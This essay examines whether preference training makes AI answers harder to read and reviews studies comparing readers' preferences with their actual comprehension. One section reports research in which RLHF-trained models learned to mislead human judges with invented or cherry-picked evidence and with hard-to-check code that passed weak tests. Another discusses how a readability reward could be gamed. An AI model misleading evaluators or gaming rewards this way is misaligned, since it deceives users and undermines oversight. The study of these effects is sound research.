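Pressure to keep answers short fits the dense sentences better than it fits the complaints about whole answers. The AI Downside's *‘It Answers in Poetry Now’* (2026) collects Reddit posts from users who found Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT wordier as well as harder to read. In *Both Columns, One Vendor*, Maier (2026) notes that within a week of Opus 5's release, users complained that it buried answers in explanation. These are selected anecdotes, and one of the two sources is a site devoted to AI's downsides. But in the TREC comparison, the GPT-5.6-Sol system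 also wrote longer reports and longer sentences than the GLM-5 system, which a simple drive to save tokens wouldn't explain.

Some of the sentence-level features may have other causes. People often leave out "that" in casual speech, so labellers who like a friendly tone could encourage models to do the same. Describing a conversation as "eating its own tail" takes more words than saying it is "going in circles", so a taste for vivid phrases would explain it better than a need to save tokens. Some other phrases with inanimate subjects do save words, though, as when a problem "bites".

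The blogger cmart (2026), in *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?*, doubts that preference labels produced Claude's style, because authors have competed for readers for centuries without ending up with it. But a labeller sees only one pair of answers at a time, so the labels can't record that a phrase that seems lively in one answer can become tiresome by the hundredth.

Jargon doesn't help to decide between the two accounts, because both predict it. A technical term may impress a labeller, and it also replaces a longer explanation. The two pressures can therefore reinforce each other. The hypothetical jargon bonus multiplied the odds of jargon by 5.8 at β = 0.1. If there is also a penalty of 0.01 per token, and the term saves 20 tokens of explanation, the penalty alone multiplies the odds by 7.4. The bonus and the penalty together multiply them by 43, whether the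 developer adds the rewards in one stage of training or applies them in two.

The two pressures could also combine when one favours length and the other brevity. If labels reward an answer for making more points while a penalty lowers its score for every token, the best-scoring answer makes many points in as few words as possible. Such an answer could be long and still leave out words that a reader needs. That would fit both the grammar of current models and the complaints about the length of their answers, but nobody has tested it by training one model with each pressure separately and then with both.

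## What harder prose does to readers' understanding

Someone can like an answer without understanding it, and a preference label doesn't record whether they understood it. For example, a user might ask whether a price that goes up by 20% and then down by 20% ends where it started, and like the answer without understanding it.

Answer A: "No. Sequential proportional adjustments compound multiplicatively rather than additively, producing a net increase of 4%."

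Answer B: "No. Say a coat costs £100. It goes up to £120. Then the shop takes off 20% of £120, which is £24, so you pay £96."

A labeller may choose A because it sounds more expert, and may feel sure they understood it. But if you then ask what a £50 coat would cost after the same two changes, the labeller works from A and says £52. The correct price is £48, because the changes lower the price by 4%. The labeller didn't notice A's error because A shows no working, whereas B lets a reader check each step.

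The example involves four outcomes that studies often merge: liking a text, feeling that one understands it, answering questions about it correctly, and spotting its errors. The label records only the first, that the labeller liked A better.

Many studies measure only how well people feel they understand. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) added AI-written explanations to charts that show how an AI system reached its predictions. People's ratings of their own understanding rose by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and their trust rose by 0.26. They may well have understood the charts better, but self-ratings can't establish that.

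### What plainer wording does for understanding

In a large trial, Google researchers tested what people had understood (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025, *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*). They had a Gemini model simplify 31 short texts on medicine, biology, law, finance, literature and technology while keeping as much of the information as possible. The 4,563 participants, none of whom reported a background in the subject they read about, saw the original, the simplified version or both, then answered two multiple-choice questions about each text.

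People who read the simplified versions answered 48.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for people who read the originals, a difference of 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). Each question had five options, so a person who guessed would be right 20% of the time. If everyone either knew the answer or guessed, about 35% of readers knew it after reading the simplified version and 30% after reading the original.

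The gain from simpler wording varied by subject, from 3.5 points for law and 5.5 for finance to 14.6 for medical research articles. The average gain was about the same when people couldn't look back at the text, so the simpler wording didn't just help them find the right line.

The simplified texts also explained more, so readers may have done better because of the plainer words, the added explanations or both. The largest gain on any question, 38 points, came from a passage about a lung disease. The original refers to "emphysematous destruction of lung parenchyma". The simplified version says that emphysema damages the lung tissue and adds that emphysema is a disease of the air sacs. The passage grew from 90 words to 115.

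*Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2022) looked more closely at which features make legal language hard to understand. Contracts contained far more rare jargon, passives, unusual capital letters and centre-embedded clauses than nine other kinds of English. A centre-embedded clause sits in the middle of another one, as in the earlier sentence about the ice, the boat and the wind. In two experiments with 184 people, readers recalled and understood less from excerpts with these features than from excerpts without them. Centre-embedded clauses reduced recall more than the other features did, probably because the reader has to hold the start of one clause in memory while reading another.

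Readers remember more from plain prose, even when they know the vocabulary and the subject. According to MIT News, people who weren't lawyers typically recalled about 38% of a legal text and between 45% and 50% of a plain version. In a repeat of the test, lawyers recalled about 45% of the legal text and more than 50% of the plain version.

This is good evidence that convoluted sentences can reduce understanding, but AI prose is rarely as convoluted as a contract. Clark and colleagues found that most large models put more distance between linked words than human writers do, but such distance had little measurable effect in the eye-tracking study of news articles. The harm is probably serious only when the interruptions are long or nested.

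### Whether people prefer the answers that help them

In July 2026, the Austrian newspaper Heute reported in *Diese Schwäche bremst selbst die beste KI aus* (2026) that many users fail to understand AI answers even when the answers are correct. The evidence appears to come from a study by the search analytics company SISTRIX and the content-marketing firm Wortliga. According to PPC Land (2026), the companies scored 2,112 business texts by Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT on a 100-point scale for readability and quality. The average was 44.1, below the 60 a text needs to count as acceptable. Leadersnet's *Studie stellt KI-Texten im Marketing schlechtes Zeugnis aus* (2026) summarises the problem as clichés, convoluted sentences and officialese.

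Those criticisms of the writing may be fair, but PPC Land describes no test with readers, and a low readability score doesn't show that users failed to understand anything.

*Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) measured both readers' opinions of AI texts and their understanding of them. The researchers took 50 medical research abstracts that already had a human-written plain-language summary, and had GPT-4 write six more summaries of each under different instructions. Then 150 American crowdworkers without medical training rated the summaries and answered three multiple-choice questions about each study's motivation, methods and results.

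The crowdworkers rated the AI and human summaries about the same for simplicity, coherence and accuracy. All six kinds of AI summary scored as easier to read on three readability formulas, including Flesch-Kincaid. Yet people answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human summaries. On a separate test, in which people wrote down what they remembered, the differences weren't significant.

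Readers may have done better with the human summaries because of their content rather than their clarity. If GPT-4 left out the reason for a study, its readers would get the question about motivation wrong however clear the prose was. The human summaries were also shorter, so a hurried reader would get through more of them. Whatever the cause, neither the ratings nor the formulas revealed the difference.

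People who rated a summary as simpler or more coherent also tended to answer slightly better, perhaps because they had understood it. Guo and colleagues also tested ten automatic measures. One of them, LENS, is trained on human preferences to score simplified texts, much as a reward model is, but its scores had no significant relation to how well people answered.

Unlike the work above, *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) collected people's choices between two answers and then measured which answer was more useful. Language models wrote two step-by-step plans for each of 300 maths and trivia questions. The 126 users picked the plan they thought would help more, then tried to answer the question with one of the two, assigned at random. The researchers ranked the plans by how accurately and quickly people worked with them, adjusting for differences in skill.

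The plan that most users preferred was the more helpful one for 52.0% of the maths questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions, compared with 50% by chance. With 150 questions of each kind, the margin of error is about eight points, so preference may have predicted helpfulness a little, but not much. Users also did about equally well with the plan they had chosen and the one they had rejected, so different plans suiting different people doesn't explain the result.

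In one example, for a question about the director Andrew Stanton, users preferred a plan that told them to look up his "biggest box office hit" over one that asked for his "major films". The first phrase sounds more definite, but five people went to the wrong page because of it. Users answered correctly 67% of the time with the preferred plan, compared with 100% with the other. This would have been hard to predict from reading the two plans.

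The six reward models that Balepur and colleagues tested had a similar weakness. On trivia questions, their choices matched users' preferences 63% of the time on average, but matched the more helpful plan only 52% of the time. The gap was small on maths questions (58% against 56%).

Users favoured shorter plans, and Flesch scores had no significant relation to their choices in either subject. In trivia, plans with lower reading ease helped people slightly more, which Balepur and colleagues think is because they were more specific. The study shows that labels can miss what helps people, but it doesn't support the claim that labels favour text that is harder to read.

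The most direct test would be to give people two versions of the same AI answer, one harder to read than the other, record which they prefer, and measure what other readers understand from each. No published study seems to have done this with ordinary chatbot answers.

### When readers miss errors

A labeller who can't follow an answer can't easily see what is wrong with it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training on human approval makes errors harder to catch. They trained a small Llama 2 model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena preferences. They also trained a small programming model.

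Then 35 people with experience in careful reading, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the answers. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. None of the judges knew whether an output came from before or after the training. The table compares outputs on problems that the model got wrong both before and after it.

| Task | Reward in training | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
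|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on a passage | Learned from judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions on a passage | Learned from Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' outputs more often overall, by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the models were hardly more accurate. The judges weren't being lazy, since they earned more for correct judgements and the programmers among them spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on those written before training.

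The judges, however, had only three minutes for each question, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or well over 3,000 words. Few people could read a quarter of a passage in that time, so the judges had to rely on the model's argument. A labeller who has a long AI answer and no way to check it is in much the same position.

Harder prose doesn't seem to have caused the errors on the reading task. The trained model invented or selected more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself. Its arguments may be easier to read than the muddled ones they replaced. These errors are still a problem with preference training, but a separate one from reading difficulty.

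The programs became harder to read. The trained model used fewer helper functions, which divide a program into named parts, and more complicated branches and loops. The judges found the logic hard to follow and relied on running a few tests, which the faulty programs often passed. But this model's reward came from an automatic check, not from preference labels. The check used the two simplest tests, which Wen and colleagues chose to imitate how people check programs. The result therefore fits the rival explanation at least as well.

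When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often. Kirchner and colleagues found that even rewarding correct answers made maths solutions harder to judge, so accurate checking doesn't always solve the problem.

Later experiments have produced conflicting results on whether AI explanations help people catch mistakes. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people answers to difficult science and maths problems from an Indian entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong. Each group had 25 people, who earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

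In a study by Palod and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers, but also slightly better at telling them apart. People who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the correct answers and 53% of the wrong ones. With an explanation arguing for the answer, they accepted 75% of the correct ones and 58% of the wrong ones. The study had so few people that the increase in wrong answers accepted could easily be chance. Palod and colleagues conclude that explanations persuade people without informing them, but their figures are more mixed.

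People caught more wrong answers when the explanation also argued against the answer. They accepted 68% of the correct answers and 47% of the wrong ones, for an overall accuracy of 60.4%. Readers can also underrate a text that helps them. The model's raw reasoning led to the same overall accuracy, although people rated such reasoning among the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer.

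Readers who feel they understand an explanation can also be good at catching errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the American law school entrance test with AI help. They rated a language model's explanations as clearer than experts' explanations, and got 72.5% of the questions right with the model's, compared with 55.5% with the experts'. With the model's explanations, they also corrected 47.5% of the AI's mistakes, which was more than with any other kind of help but still less than half.

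### What simplification can cost

The simplified lung disease passage, which produced the largest gain in the Google trial, also contains an error. The original calls the disease "increasingly recognized", meaning that doctors identify it more often, but the simplified version says it is "becoming more common". More diagnoses don't necessarily mean that more people have the disease, and a reader who sees only the simplified version can't notice the change. A question about what happens to the lungs wouldn't reveal this error.

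Guidroz and colleagues had tried hard to prevent such errors, which suggests that less careful simplification introduces more of them. *FactPICO* (2024) reports a clear trade-off between simplicity and accuracy in medical summaries by three older models. GPT-4 and Llama 2 added more unsupported claims than Alpaca did. But a model that copies most of its source has little chance to introduce errors, so part of the trade-off may reflect how much each model rewrote.

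Simplification can also discard precision that some readers need. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), scientists and engineers compared research summaries from other fields with AI simplifications. They favoured the simplified version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgements. The simplifications replaced some technical terms, such as "NP-hard", with general phrases. A phrase like "very difficult to solve" doesn't tell a computer scientist that the problem belongs to an exact mathematical category. An outsider may reasonably prefer the general phrase, but the resulting label would record the lost meaning as an improvement.

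In the SISTRIX and Wortliga study, telling a model to "write clearly" raised the readability part of the score to 79.4, but the texts also lost detail about their subject.

Easier text can make people more confident than their understanding justifies. In the Google trial, confidence rose by 0.24 points and perceived ease by 0.33 on five-point scales. Confidence rose significantly even in biology and literature, where Guidroz and colleagues don't highlight gains in accuracy. They warn that a rise in confidence is a poor measure of comprehension. These results don't prove overconfidence, because they don't show that people became surer of their wrong answers.

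It isn't clear whether experts are better off with technical prose. *Know Your Audience* (2024) compared readers' ratings of summaries at three levels of complexity. Readers who knew least about the topic found the simplest version much easier to read and felt they understood it much better. Among the most knowledgeable readers, none of the differences was significant, so there was no clear sign that simplification helped or hurt them. These results are ratings rather than test scores, but in the legal study, lawyers did remember more from plain versions.

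A writer can often avoid the trade-off by keeping the technical term and explaining it. The simplified lung passage keeps "immunomodulatory factors" and adds a six-word explanation, "substances that control the immune system". This gives experts the precise term and lets beginners learn it.

### Rewarding understanding directly

The simplest way to reward readable prose would be to add the Flesch score to the reward. A model could then raise its reward by cutting sentences into pieces. Take these two versions:

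- "The pump stopped because the filter was blocked, so the room flooded."
- "The pump stopped. The filter was blocked. The room flooded."

The first version has a Flesch score of 89, and the second, choppier version has a score of 102. The choppy version leaves out that the blocked filter stopped the pump and that this caused the flood, so a reader could just as easily think the flood blocked the filter. If the developer gave 0.01 of reward for each Flesch point, training at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the choppy version by about 3.7. The model would get more reward for dropping "because" and "so", which show how the facts are connected.

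Another approach would be to prefer the answer that spreads its information more evenly, as measured by the surprisal of each word. Suppose four words carry 2, 2, 14 and 2 bits, so the third is very unexpected, while another four-word version carries 5 bits on each word. Both total 20 bits, but a rule that favours low variance would select the second. It would also often keep an optional "that", since the word signals a new clause and makes the next few words less surprising.

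This rule would discourage sudden dense phrases. But text in which every word carried 14 bits would be even and still exhausting to read, so the rule would also have to account for the average bits per word. Shain and colleagues found that reading time rises in proportion to surprisal, so the two 20-bit wordings should take about equally long to read. Any benefit would have to come from fewer misreadings rather than faster reading.

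Guidroz and colleagues scored simplified texts on both readability and accuracy. They used the score to improve a model's instructions automatically over 824 rounds, without training the model itself. One AI model rated each text's readability from 1 to 10, and another broke the original into separate claims and checked for each one in the simplified version. The score was the readability rating minus a penalty for errors, with a false statement counting twice as much as a missing claim. Developers could use a score like this as a training reward. Unlike a Flesch score, it would penalise the choppy version if the checker detected the missing causes, but the lung passage shows that such a checker can still miss a change in meaning.

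A developer could also make labels from comprehension itself. One person reads answer A, another reads answer B, and both take the same short test. The answer whose reader does better becomes the chosen one. These labels would be noisy. With one question per reader and the average accuracies from the Google trial, the simplified version would win in

$$\frac{0.482 \times 0.557}{0.482 \times 0.557 + 0.443 \times 0.518} \approx 0.54$$

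of the pairs that have a winner. In about half of all pairs, both readers would be right or both wrong, and there would be no label.

A developer would need roughly 2,600 answers per version to establish which version of a single text was clearer, for a gain of this size. But a reward model learns from many pairs at once. A 54% win rate for the clearer version is about as strong as the preference for jargon in the Skywork labels, and training could amplify it in the same way. At β = 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the clearer version by nearly 5.

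The questions would need to be designed carefully. Questions written by someone who had seen one of the answers might favour its wording, so Guidroz and colleagues wrote theirs without seeing the simplified texts. In their pilot studies, people searched long texts for the answer to a question instead of reading them, and many people who had to answer in their own words wrote too little to show what they had understood. A model could also learn to emphasise the kinds of facts that tests cover and neglect everything else.

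An AI reader would be cheaper than human readers. Of the ten automatic measures that Guo and colleagues tested, only QAEval was significantly related to people's comprehension. It generates questions from a reference text and checks whether a model can answer them from the summary. In the study of plans, an AI agent's success predicted which plan would help people in 57% of maths questions and 63% of trivia questions, somewhat better than users' preferences did. But an AI reader may easily handle prose that people struggle to understand, so developers would still have to compare its results with human readers' results.

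Those readers should resemble the people who will use the answer. HelpSteer3-Preference required annotators to have relevant degrees for science questions, which makes sense for judging accuracy, but a chemist is a poor judge of whether a beginner will understand an answer about chemistry. Asking people how much they know isn't a reliable way to match them to the answer's users. In the study by Guo and colleagues, about half of the responses from self-described experts had no correct answers, which suggests that some of those people weren't reading.

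For many requests, a developer could skip the test and observe whether the answer works. Balepur and colleagues recommend collecting more such feedback. Their study cost about $4,000 and recorded 4,388 attempts to use a plan, or less than a dollar per attempt, although some participants received course credit instead of money. Feedback from use therefore need not cost more than an ordinary human label. It is harder to collect for requests such as explaining a poem, where there is no clear moment of success. Balepur and colleagues also want to keep preferences as part of the reward, because people did not ask for an answer that helps them but that they dislike reading.
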